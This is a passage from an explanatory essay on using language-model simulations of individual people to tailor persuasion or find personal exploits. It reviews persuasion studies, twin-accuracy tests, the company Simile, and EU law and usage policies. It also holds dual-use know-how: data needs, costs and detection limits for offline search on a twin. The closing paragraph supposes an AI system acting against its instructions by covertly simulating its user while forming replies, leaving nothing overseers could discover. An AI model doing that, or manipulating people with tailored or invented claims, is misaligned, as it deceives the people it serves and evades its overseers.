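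George and colleagues also report that they could predict how susceptible individuals were from their fixed points before any manipulation, with a correlation of −0.60. That is strong for this kind of research, but it may only reflect that people who started further from a common end point had further to move. The slope they report is −0.86 log-odds of susceptibility for each log-odds of starting preference, which suggests that susceptibility means how far someone's preference moved. If everyone ended up with about the same preference wherever they began, the slope would be −1, which isn't far from the reported value.

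Even if the prediction holds up, it is about which people one kind of reward schedule can steer, not which input would suit which person. It resembles the person signal in the earlier split of survey answers. A fraudster could use it to choose victims, but not to find the woman who thinks seven times eight is 58.

George and colleagues propose using the method for defence. An auditor would fit a small network to each user's activity on a service, find the fixed point, and treat a drift outside the normal range as evidence that the service was manipulating its rewards. This might suit an app that hands out points or likes thousands of times, but a single well-chosen letter would not produce such a record of repeated interactions.

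### Pictures made for one brain

Studies of vision come closer to testing a model of one individual. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) describes a search for images that people see differently. The researchers used neural networks that recognize handwritten digits to generate images on the boundary between two answers, such as 3 and 5. They asked 246 people which digit they saw, in 123,000 trials with nearly 20,000 images. This produced a collection of images on which people's answers varied widely.

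Many inputs on a network's decision boundary look like noise to people. To avoid these, the researchers first asked people whether images looked like digits, then trained a second model on the answers and used it to limit the search to images that people would recognize.

*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) applies the same approach to facial expressions, with 66 people, 1,678 images and 22,450 trials. It proposes that people draw the line between one expression and another in different places. If each person does so consistently, a picture near the line might look angry to one person and tired to another, and models of the two people could find such pictures. Each participant gave hundreds of answers about pictures of the relevant kind, which provides much more evidence than an interview would.

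The clearest comparison between personal and general models measured brain activity instead of judgements. In *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023) built models that predict how strongly parts of the brain respond to a picture. They measured the responses with functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood flow. Their first experiment used a model of a group of people to choose pictures that should produce the strongest response. These pictures produced a stronger response than pictures the model rated as average, and the gain was larger where the model was more accurate, as the formula for expected gain implies.

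In Gu and colleagues' second experiment, pictures generated from a model fitted to one person produced stronger responses in that person than pictures generated from the group model or from models of other people. The comparison with other people's models matters most because, if the pictures had worked only by suiting human brains in general, another person's model should have done just as well.

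Searching a model of one person has worked better on that person than searching a general model. But the measured effect was a strong response in a visual area of the brain, which isn't a belief or a choice and doesn't make anyone act against their own interests. Such a personal model also requires brain scans, which few people would provide unknowingly.

### From games to conversation

The successful searches had unusually good data. The model for the game with two squares was trained on about 48,000 choices from that same game, and the model for the rare shapes on about 270,000 responses. The trust game data had only 2,320 decisions, but the trustee had repaid at random, so the data included people's reactions to every size of repayment the adversary could later use. A twin's record may contain hundreds of answers but no reactions to the kind of letter the searcher is considering.

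Dezfouli and colleagues point out that an adversary may push the model into situations missing from its data, where its predictions are poor. To limit this, they kept their networks small, with between 3 and 10 internal units for each game. If a strategy fails on people, they suggest adding the new results to the data, refitting the model and searching again. That works when there are fresh volunteers for each round, but with a single target, each round means approaching the same person again.

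The searches also had few options to explore. The trustee had five possible repayments in each of ten rounds, which gives about 9.8 million sequences. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives about ten times as many two-word phrases. The small networks in these experiments began with no knowledge of people. Language models can cope with the larger number of options because they have learned a great deal about how people use words, but that knowledge is mostly about what people have in common.

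Another difference is that the adversaries in the games with squares and money controlled what happened to the players, while a persuader often controls only what someone hears. Players had little reason to doubt a reward they had received, but someone who reads a letter promising a reward may doubt it, since the promise may be false and the reader may have heard such promises before. The players also did not know that anything was trying to steer them, had no time to ask a friend, and could lose only cents.

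Effects tend to shrink outside such settings. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a review of nudges, which are small changes in how choices are presented. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the review estimated an average Cohen's *d* of 0.04, compared with 1.16 for RaCaS. Players had little at stake in the game beyond the next cent, so their choices may have been much easier to shift than choices about savings or diet.

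Li and Yin's experiment carries over to open conversation better than the games do, because its participants judged people and texts, and its model was only moderately accurate. But the experiment still had a fixed set of scores to adjust and a yes-or-no decision to predict, while a person in conversation can change the subject, ask who wants to know, or say nothing.

No one seems to have published a study that involved searching on a language-model twin and then trying the result on the person the twin represents. Gu and colleagues' second experiment suggests how to run one. Each participant would see two messages about a harmless choice, one found by searching on their own twin and the other by searching on a stranger's twin. If the first worked better on average, the twins would have captured something individual that matters for influence.

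Such a test would probably have to be large. If the messages from people's own twins did better by a twentieth of the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two reactions, researchers would need about 3,100 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. That is three times as many as Park and colleagues interviewed.

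## How much does tailoring to one person add to persuasion?

Even a perfect twin would add little if people respond to messages in much the same way, because a searcher could find the best letter for the target by testing letters on strangers. The benefit of tailoring therefore limits what any twin could add.

### When two people need different messages

Suppose Dora's neighbour Eric might also get one of the two bypass leaflets. The table shows two ways he and Dora might react, in points of added support.

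| | Quieter streets | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Similar tastes: Dora | 6 | 3 |
| Similar tastes: Eric | 4 | 1 |
| Opposite tastes: Dora | 6 | 2 |
| Opposite tastes: Eric | 1 | 5 |

If Dora and Eric have similar tastes, Dora is easier to persuade, but the leaflet about quieter streets beats the other by three points for both of them. Trying the leaflets on Eric would show which one to send Dora. If their tastes are opposite, sending both neighbours the same leaflet gains 3.5 points on average, whichever leaflet it is, while sending each the one that suits them gains 5.5.

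The person-by-message interaction is what remains of a reaction after subtracting the message's average effect and the person's general tendency to be persuaded. It is zero when the neighbours have similar tastes and two points, up or down, when they have opposite tastes. An interaction doesn't always make tailoring worthwhile. If the leaflet about quieter streets moved Dora by 6 points and Eric by 4, and the one about jobs moved them by 1 and 3, the first leaflet would have a larger advantage with Dora, but both should still get it.

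With many candidate messages, what matters is how the variance of this interaction compares with the variance between the messages' average effects. Under the same bell-curve assumptions as the earlier formula for expected gain, and with error-free testing in both cases,

gain from a perfect twin ÷ gain from testing on strangers = √(1 + interaction variance ÷ variance between messages)

If the interaction variance is a tenth of the variance between messages, a perfect twin gains only 5 per cent more than strangers would. If the two variances are equal, it gains 41 per cent more, and if the interaction variance is three times as large, it gains twice as much as strangers would.

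In the survey answers that Ahn and colleagues analysed, differences between individuals had about 1.6 times the variance of the average answers to different questions. If reactions to messages varied in the same way, using a perfect simulation of a person to choose messages would produce about 60 per cent more persuasion than choosing the message that works best on average. But the same argument may shift people with different opinions by similar amounts.

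### People who disagree can still move alike

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2022) argues from a series of randomized trials that when American partisans of both parties get the same information, their views move in the same direction by about the same amount. For example, if Democrats' support for a policy rises from 70 to 75, Republicans' might rise from 30 to 35. The information works equally well on both groups, though they still disagree as much as before. Coppock also argues that information rarely if ever pushes people the other way, and that nearly everyone moves towards it at least a little.

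Adverts seem to follow the same pattern. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, tested 49 adverts from the 2016 presidential election on 34,000 people in 59 experiments. The effects were small whatever the context, message, sender or receiver. If the adverts also differed little from one another in effect, even testing them on strangers to find the best one would have added little persuasion.

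Even when groups respond similarly on average, the individuals in them may respond differently. Suppose an argument moves half of all Democrats by ten points and the other half not at all, and does the same to Republicans. Both parties move by five points on average, but an accurate simulation of a person might show which half that person belongs to.

Coppock's evidence also concerns ordinary persuasion, in which people receive information and adjust their views. If one person would accept a reason on reflection, others often would too, which may be why people's views move in parallel. Exploits work through mistakes and weaknesses, which may vary more from person to person.

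### Picking from a stock of adverts

Microtargeting means choosing messages according to recipients' personal characteristics. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) estimated how much this adds to persuasion in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, more than 23,000 people either read basic information about a policy or watched one of many video adverts about it. The policies were an immigration bill and a universal basic income. The researchers then used the results to train a machine-learning model to identify which adverts suited which kinds of people.

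The researchers then showed more than 5,000 people either the advert that had worked best overall, a random one, or the one the model picked for people like them. Picking by a single characteristic, such as party, could be 70 per cent more persuasive than showing everyone the best advert. Using more characteristics, up to four, did not increase persuasion further.

The gain varied a good deal between the two policies and was even smaller in a second experiment on a less common kind of campaign. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that targeting is often a good idea but "clearly not mind control".

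So some differences in how people respond were worth exploiting, but the model learned them from data on other people. Four yes-or-no characteristics divide people into 16 groups, which leaves far fewer people in each from whom to learn what works, so the lack of benefit from extra characteristics doesn't show that people are otherwise alike.

Rand also pointed out that an online seller learns who buys and can keep improving its targeting, while a political campaign seldom gets such reliable feedback. A fraudster would also get reliable feedback, because they would see whether each target pays.

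### Messages written for one reader

A language model can write a new message for each reader instead of choosing from prewritten ones. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested such messages with 8,587 people in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. GPT-4 wrote short messages on four political issues, using up to nine facts about the reader, such as age, education and party. Other participants got a generic message or one tailored to details that didn't match them.

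| Message | Average effect on support, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Generic | 6.20 |
| Tailored to the reader | 4.83 |
| Tailored to the wrong facts | 3.12 |

The difference between the generic and correctly tailored messages could easily be chance. Messages tailored to nine facts did no better than messages tailored to one. On one issue, support for NATO, tailoring to wrong facts made messages much less persuasive, with an effect of 0.96 points, compared with 5.62 for correct tailoring and 8.37 for the generic message. Someone who uses an inaccurate simulation of a person to choose a message runs the same risk of tailoring it to wrong facts.

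Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the most persuasive argument for a policy may depend more on the policy than on the reader. They also suggest that GPT-4 may have represented each group's beliefs inaccurately or as stereotypes, in which case a better model of the reader might help. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, they agreed with critics that the result doesn't rule out effective tailoring by AI.

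Other tests have also found little benefit. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found no evidence that tailored messages beat a single generic one, and most of its AI treatments changed attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. An article on the LSE Impact Blog (2025) reports that very narrow targeting was not uniquely powerful even for climate policy, which it describes as a good opportunity for such targeting because different groups prefer different policies.

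Tailoring to personality has had more success. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports four studies in which adverts that matched the reader's personality had a small but consistent advantage. It estimates that showing matched adverts to 100,000 people would persuade about 2,500 more of them. But the studies measured how persuasive people found the adverts, and someone can find an advert persuasive without changing their mind.

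Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, consider the benefits of microtargeting well established. In three studies, they added pop-up warnings to adverts tailored to personality, and the adverts still kept an advantage. The tailoring would be an exploit only if readers minded it and were swayed anyway, and they may not have minded.

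### Debating someone whose details you know

The most striking figure in favour of tailoring comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people debated political and social questions for ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

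When GPT-4 had these facts about a participant, the participant's odds of ending up closer to its side were 81 per cent higher than when debating a person who lacked them. When the two opponents weren't equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64 per cent of the time. Human opponents were no more persuasive with the facts than without them.

The 81 per cent combines the effect of the facts with the effect of debating GPT-4 instead of a person. The effect of the facts alone is the difference between GPT-4 with them and GPT-4 without them. The paper originally reported that this difference was statistically significant, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed an error in the calculation. The corrected estimate is that the facts raised the odds by 49 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from a 3 per cent reduction to a 128 per cent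 increase.

A real benefit from tailoring is still quite possible, since each version of GPT-4 had only 150 debates. If the true effect is as large as the estimate, the study would have needed about 350 debates per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Salvi and colleagues found that the tailored and untailored arguments differed little in style, so any benefit probably came from which arguments GPT-4 used.

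### What adds more than tailoring

A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), measured this more precisely. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The average conversation moved people 9.4 percentage points towards the model's side. The table shows how much various changes added.

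| Change | Percentage points added |
|---|---|
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | 3.50 |
| Choosing each reply with a reward model (Llama models) | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Training with ten times as much computing power | 1.59 |
| Using personal data | 0.43 |

The personal data included the participant's initial opinion, their written explanation of it and, in some versions, nine demographic and political facts. The benefit of tailoring was clearly above zero (plausible range 0.22 to 0.64 points) but less than a twentieth of the average effect. Tailoring looked more useful with the simulated people in *Ψ-Bench*, although the influence score used there isn't directly comparable.

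One of the study's three ways of using personal data is close to an offline search on a twin. The researchers trained a reward model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuader generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the participant the one with the highest predicted effect. In the tailored version, the reward model also used the participant's personal data, so it predicted that person's reaction, though it didn't answer as them the way a twin would. The personal data added less than one point.

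However, a chatbot without personal data still learns about people from what they write during the conversation, so the 0.43 points measure only what prior information adds to that. This might underestimate the value of prior information for a letter, whose writer can't learn about the reader while writing, although the experiment with GPT-4's written messages found no clear benefit either.

### Saying everything instead of choosing

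Tailoring may also add little because a chatbot can use more arguments instead. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. On political issues, the AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 percentage points and professional canvassers by 5.9. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with the debaters' 54, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

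Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several reasons why more claims might persuade better. One is that a longer list is more likely to include the argument that suits the listener. In the bypass example, this would mean sending both leaflets to both neighbours. If that is the reason, tailoring could add little even if people differ greatly in which arguments persuade them, because the persuader doesn't need to know which argument will work.

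Someone who can send only one short letter can't do this. It is also a poor way to deliver an exploit, because a target who notices several failed tricks will distrust the next one.

The 2026 experiments show how well a general approach works, though they didn't compare tailored with untailored AI. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was statistically significant in 45 of 49 subgroups, defined by characteristics such as demographics, politics and psychology. The human persuaders said that in most of their conversations they had relied more on stories, questions or the other person's values than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on facts.

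The same held when money was involved. Participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI had instructions to persuade everybody the same way, by explaining what individual donations achieve. It raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

Most of this is presumably ordinary persuasion, but some of it relies on falsehoods. In the 2025 study, the most persuasive combinations of model and method made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate. In the 2026 experiments, whether people thought their partner had made things up was nearly unrelated to the share of false claims, and false claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones.

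Changing someone's mind with an invented statistic is an exploit, because they would object if they knew it was invented. This doesn't require a simulated twin of the person, because hardly anyone can check 22 claims during a chat. But the falsehoods may not have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

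### What an average can hide

All these trials report averages, and an average of 0.43 points could mean that personal data makes a chatbot slightly more persuasive with everybody. It could also mean that the data makes no difference for 139 people in 140 and moves the remaining person by 60 points, because the chatbot has found a weakness of theirs. Researchers could look for the second pattern by comparing how many people moved by more than 50 points with and without tailoring.

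*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* similarly argues that studies of online campaigns mostly report average effects and so neglect differences between the groups that campaigns target. It cites a large field experiment in which social media campaigns had no average effect but affected particular subgroups.

The large chatbot study limits how common such weaknesses can be. At the top of its plausible range, 0.64 points, tailoring could have moved at most about one person in 90 by 60 points, assuming it didn't make the chatbot less persuasive with everyone else. But that limit applies only to weaknesses a chatbot could find from a few facts and a short written opinion while arguing about politics. None of the trials described here gave the persuader anything like a two-hour interview. More data might help, although twins built from detailed records still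 miss most of what distinguishes one person's survey answers from another's.

Another limitation is that the participants were volunteers in online studies. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who wouldn't agree to such conversations may respond differently. A recently widowed man or a woman hiding her debts may be much easier to exploit than the average volunteer, but researchers couldn't ethically test how to exploit them.

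Participants also talked to strangers, usually for about ten minutes. The AI's effect on political attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over the following five to ten months. A persuader who returned every week might do better by remembering what had worked and using it to improve the tailoring. But each attempt would be a trial on the real person, which offline search is meant to avoid.

Trials on political topics may understate the value of tailoring, because a policy is the same for everyone and many of the arguments for it are public. A decision about whether to lend money to a brother depends on the brother, and a letter about it has to mention him, so there is no generic letter to compare it with. Knowing the facts is clearly valuable here, but anyone who has the record can use them without running a simulation. A twin would add a prediction of which of several well-informed letters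 would work best, and these trials don't measure the value of that prediction.

When an exploit relies on one person's particular mistake, nearly all of its effect comes from the interaction between the message and that person. The £58 bill fools almost no one who checks it, so its average effect is close to zero, but it works every time on the woman who remembers seven eights as 58. Evidence that people respond alike to good arguments doesn't show that they make the same mistakes.

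## Who could build a simulation of a given person, and what restrains them?

Anyone building a twin first needs a record of the person. Researchers, companies, friends and AI assistants all hold such records, but some reveal much more than others.

### Records people give willingly

Park and colleagues built twins of the same 1,052 people from several kinds of record, so the kinds of record can be compared directly. The table shows how often the twins built from each kind matched people's answers on the General Social Survey.

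| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| A paragraph people wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| A two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |

The paragraph, which is much like an online profile, added almost nothing over always picking the most common answer, which scores 59.3 per cent. Twins with interviews did better than twins with surveys on work, religion and well-being, but worse on attitudes.

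Participants earned $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, so cost is not a major obstacle. But this method requires a two-hour interview with the person, so someone who wants to build a twin in secret has to use existing records instead.

### Shopping and public posts

Shops, banks and pharmacies have years of records about their customers. No published test seems to show how well a simulation built only from a customer's purchases matches that customer. The nearest evidence is a study cited by Park and colleagues, in which people agreed to share a record of their everyday computer use and a model accurately predicted their later behaviour from it.

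A large company may not need twins. Park and colleagues also trained decision trees, a conventional statistical method, on other participants' answers to the target questions. The trees scored 72.6 per cent, about the same as the best prompted twins. A retailer that has sent the same offers to thousands of customers already has this kind of data. Twins would be more useful to it for planning an offer that no customer has received yet.

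Anyone can read public posts, but short ones seem to reveal little. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi and three co-authors gave GPT-4 and three small open models the Facebook posts of 125 people, an average of 867 words each. The models then answered a 60-question personality test as each person, producing trait scores from 1 to 5.

With the posts, GPT-4's average error on openness to experience fell from 0.58 to 0.50. Gemma, one of the small models, had an error of 0.49 with the posts and 0.47 without them. Most people in this sample were very open, so a model could do well by assuming that everybody was. Even GPT-4 was much less accurate for the least open quarter of people, with an error of 1.1, than for the most open quarter, with an error of about 0.2.

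Posts did improve GPT-4's results on agreeableness, and two of the small models' results on conscientiousness for some people. Longer texts didn't reliably reduce the error.

The posts may not be the only problem, because the small models often struggled even when given a person's actual trait scores. All four models are also old, and 867 words is only about two pages. The study is therefore weak evidence of what a current model could do with ten years of someone's posts.

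### Private messages

In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a twin of the lead author from a much richer record, 434,085 messages that he and nearly 3,000 other people had exchanged over about ten years. The twin also drew on his personality scores, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography.

The researchers tested it with a game in which one of his friends or colleagues chats for up to ten minutes with two partners who both claim to be him, then guesses which is real. The topic is an invented problem, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The guessers chose the real man over the twin in 13 of 20 games. When the twin played against a friend pretending to be the man, they chose the twin in 7 of 10 games.

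Either result could be due to chance. If people can really tell the man from his twin 65 per cent of the time, the researchers would need about 85 games to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The game also favours impostors. When groups of three friends played it without any AI, the guesser was right only 17 times in 30. The rules forbade personal questions unrelated to the topic, which a friend would normally use to expose an impostor.

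Two other tests suggest that imitations fool strangers more easily than friends. *Individual Turing Test* (2026) also used one volunteer's messages from about a decade. Five strangers picked the best twins' replies at least as often as his real ones, but seven people who knew him picked the real replies significantly more often. In *IMPersona* (2025), the best imitation came from a model further trained on the person's messages. It passed 44 per cent of the time with judges who knew the person, and it fooled some close relatives. The best model that relied on prompting alone passed 25 per cent of the time.

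All three tests measure whether a twin sounds like its original, but a searcher needs to know how the original would react. Sounding like a person and predicting their reactions may require different methods. In *Individual Turing Test*, Wellyanto and colleagues found that training a model on a person's messages worked better for everyday chat, while looking up relevant old messages worked better for opinions and preferences.

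Everyone who writes to a person holds part of this record. The lead author's longest conversation ran to 10,004 messages, but half of his conversations had five or fewer. A partner or old friend could therefore build a twin from a substantial record, while most acquaintances have very few messages to use. But the partner or friend already has a good idea of how the person reacts.

### Conversations with an AI assistant

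In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) asked 20 people to chat over about a month with Day, a chatbot instructed to behave like a curious friend. The study required only 40 minutes of chatting, but people talked to Day for an average of 3.3 hours and sent about 159 messages each.

A language model then answered five questions about values and personal matters as each participant, using different information each time. The participants rated how much the answers sounded like them, without knowing what information each answer was based on.

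| What the model used | How much the answers sounded like the person |
|---|---|
| The person's chats | 77% |
| Scores from a questionnaire on values | 73% |
| A random persona | 51% |
| A persona with the opposite values | 35% |

With only 20 people, the chats' lead over the questionnaire may well be due to chance, although the questionnaire reduced each person to 19 numbers. The model also used the chats to fill in the questionnaire on each person's behalf, and 15 of the 20 preferred the profile from their own answers to the one from the model's. These ratings show whether people recognized themselves, which is easier to achieve than predicting what they would do.

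A person's messages to an assistant may also reveal things that an interviewer would never ask about. If the woman who thinks seven eights are 58 uses an assistant for her household accounts, the mistake may appear in her messages. Anyone with those messages could find the exploit by reading them, without running a simulation.

### Learning from live reactions

A system in regular contact with someone can keep correcting its twin of her. It predicts how she will react to a suggestion, observes her reaction, and adds it to her record before predicting again. The smokers' twins in *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* used this kind of record, with instructions to compare each new message with the ones the smoker had already rated.

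*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes using a person's follow-up message as feedback to revise the assistant's previous answer. A model also condenses the person's earlier messages into up to five points about how they like the assistant to respond. The method is meant to make the assistant more helpful, but a system could use much the same method to learn which suggestions a person tends to go along with.

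Each correction is a trial on the real person, though, so it brings back the problems that offline search was meant to avoid. At the rate people wrote to Day, collecting 10,000 reactions would take about four years, and most would be about things like dinner or work. The system would also learn mainly about the kinds of suggestion it had already made. Her response to restaurant tips is little help in predicting how she would respond to a request for a loan.

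Regular contact makes suspicion less of a problem. People expect suggestions from an assistant, so it could try small variations without anyone noticing, whereas an odd letter from a stranger stands out. By the earlier estimate, a dozen unnoticed trials on the person are about as useful as 10,000 on a twin, so a system that talks to someone every day may gain little from a twin. A twin is more useful to somebody who has a good record of the target but can seldom approach them.

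### Simile

Joon Sung Park, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein, three of the Stanford University researchers behind the interview study of 1,052 Americans, co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of consumers. It launched in February 2026 with $100 million from investors. *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company raised another $200 million in July, at a $2 billion valuation.

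According to the news site Observer, Simile's models use data from hundreds of thousands of people who signed up for its studies. The polling company Gallup uses the models to build digital panels, and the American pharmacy chain CVS uses them for simulated focus groups. Dina reports that in autumn 2025 CVS used 400,000 twins to find ways to get patients to take their medicine. This is an attempt to learn how to influence people, although most patients would presumably approve of the aim. Neither report suggests that CVS used a patient's own twin to choose a message for that patient.

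Simile claims its twins are 85 to 99 per cent accurate. As Dina points out, these are the company's own figures, and no outside group seems to have published a test of the twins. Accuracy alone wouldn't show that they capture individuals. In the Stanford study, the best prompted twins were 92 per cent as accurate as people were at repeating their own answers, but always picking the most common answer scored 75 per cent on the same measure.

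Park has also said that Simile, which he runs, can predict about 80 per cent of the questions that financial analysts ask when a company presents its results. Companies often know which analysts will be on the call, so this sounds closer to predicting particular people, though many of the questions probably follow from the results, whoever asks them.

The company hopes eventually to simulate all eight billion people in the world. Most of them will never sign up for a study, so the company would have to rely on other data. If that data were mainly demographic, the twins would probably do little better than guessing the most common answer.

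### Consent and access

The Stanford team has published its code and overall results. Researchers can apply to use individual participants' survey answers, and their simulated twins' answers to the same questions, for academic work. The team has not released the interviews or the twins publicly, and the participants' consent rules out commercial use.

*AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes two further safeguards. Participants can see a log of how researchers use their twins, and they can withdraw their twins. Park compares a twin to genetic data and thinks it should belong to the person it represents.

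These rules protect 1,052 people from misuse of the twins Stanford holds. They can't stop anyone from building twins of the same people, or of other people, with different data, and the published code includes the AI program that conducted the interviews.

Withdrawing data also works only if nobody has kept a copy. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) built its twins from posts collected by myPersonality, a Facebook app whose users had volunteered their data for research. The dataset's owners withdrew it in about 2018 over privacy concerns, but posts from 250 people are still available on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and the study used those.

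One person's consent doesn't cover everyone else in the record. Other people wrote 61 per cent of the messages used to build the twin in *Who are you?*, or about 265,000. The researchers removed identifying details, kept the raw messages on the lead author's device and destroyed the processed ones after the study. Commercial assistants can now connect to private message archives too. Wellyanto and colleagues write that the strongest public objection to one such product was on behalf of people who had never agreed to share their side of the conversation.

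### What the law covers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to personal data even if the person has never dealt with whoever is using it. A company needs a legal basis for building a twin. It can ask for consent or argue that it has a legitimate interest that the person's interests don't outweigh. Information about health, religion, politics or sex life has stronger protection, and a long interview or message archive nearly always contains some. The company must normally tell people what it is doing, and they can object, but they are unlikely to find out about a twin built in secret in time to do so.

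The regulation doesn't apply to purely personal or household activity. A man who builds a twin of his sister from their old messages, to work out how to ask her for a loan, may well be exempt. A professional fraudster isn't exempt but is unlikely to comply. American law also has gaps. California's privacy law, for example, applies to businesses that meet certain thresholds, not to private individuals.

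Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, comes closest to a ban on exploits. It prohibits AI systems from using subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique also leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made and is likely to cause significant harm. It probably wouldn't cover the £58 bill for £56 worth of chairs, even if an AI system had devised and sent it, because losing £2 is hardly significant harm.

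The same article bans AI systems from exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban covers these widely shared weaknesses but not one particular to a single person, such as a mistake in the seven times table, so it gives little protection against exploits tailored to an individual.

Building a twin and searching on it does not alone break either ban. The bans would apply if an AI system then used the result to manipulate the person. If someone copies out the best letter and sends it themselves, lawyers could argue about whether an AI system has manipulated anyone. The Act also puts no duties on individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes, so the man who wants a loan from his sister is probably exempt here too.

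### Usage policies and cost

Large AI developers' usage policies generally forbid fraud and deceptive impersonation, and a developer can close the account of anyone it catches breaking them. A single request to imitate someone is unlikely to stand out, because people often ask chatbots to play a character and most have harmless reasons. Thousands of requests to imitate the same person and react to different letters would be easier to notice if the developer were checking for that pattern.

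Usage policies are also hard to enforce on an open model, which people can run on their own computers. The open model that Park and colleagues tested was nearly as accurate as their main one.

Searching on a commercial model isn't expensive either. Each reply from Wellyanto and colleagues' twin cost 3.9 cents, even though the prompt included a long selection of old messages. At that price, 10,000 trials would cost $390.

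### Who is bound by what

The table shows which restraints would apply to someone who builds a twin without consent and uses it to influence the original.

| Restraint | Company | Private person | AI system acting on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's access rules | Only for Stanford's data | Only for Stanford's data | Only for Stanford's data |
| EU data protection law | Yes | Often exempt | Applies to whoever runs it |
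| Article 5 of the AI Act | Yes, if significant harm is likely | Exempt if the use is purely personal | Applies to whoever makes or runs it |
| Usage policies | Yes, but hard to enforce on open models | Yes, but hard to enforce on open models | Applies to whoever holds the account |
| Laws against fraud and harassment | Yes | Yes | May apply to whoever runs it |

For a private person who wants to simulate someone, the laws against fraud and harassment matter most, because they cover what is done to the victim, whether or not a simulation helped choose the words. But they usually apply only after an attempt, and they don't cover unwelcome but legal influence, such as talking a sister into a loan. The lack of a good record of the target probably holds back more private people than any of these rules do.

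An AI system has no legal duties of its own, but the law can punish the company that runs it, which gives the company a reason to train and monitor it carefully. If the system acts against its instructions anyway, only practical limits remain, such as which records it can reach and whether anyone checks what it does with them. An assistant that someone has used for months already has a record of that person, and it might be able to simulate their reaction while working out a reply, without creating a separate twin that someone could discover.
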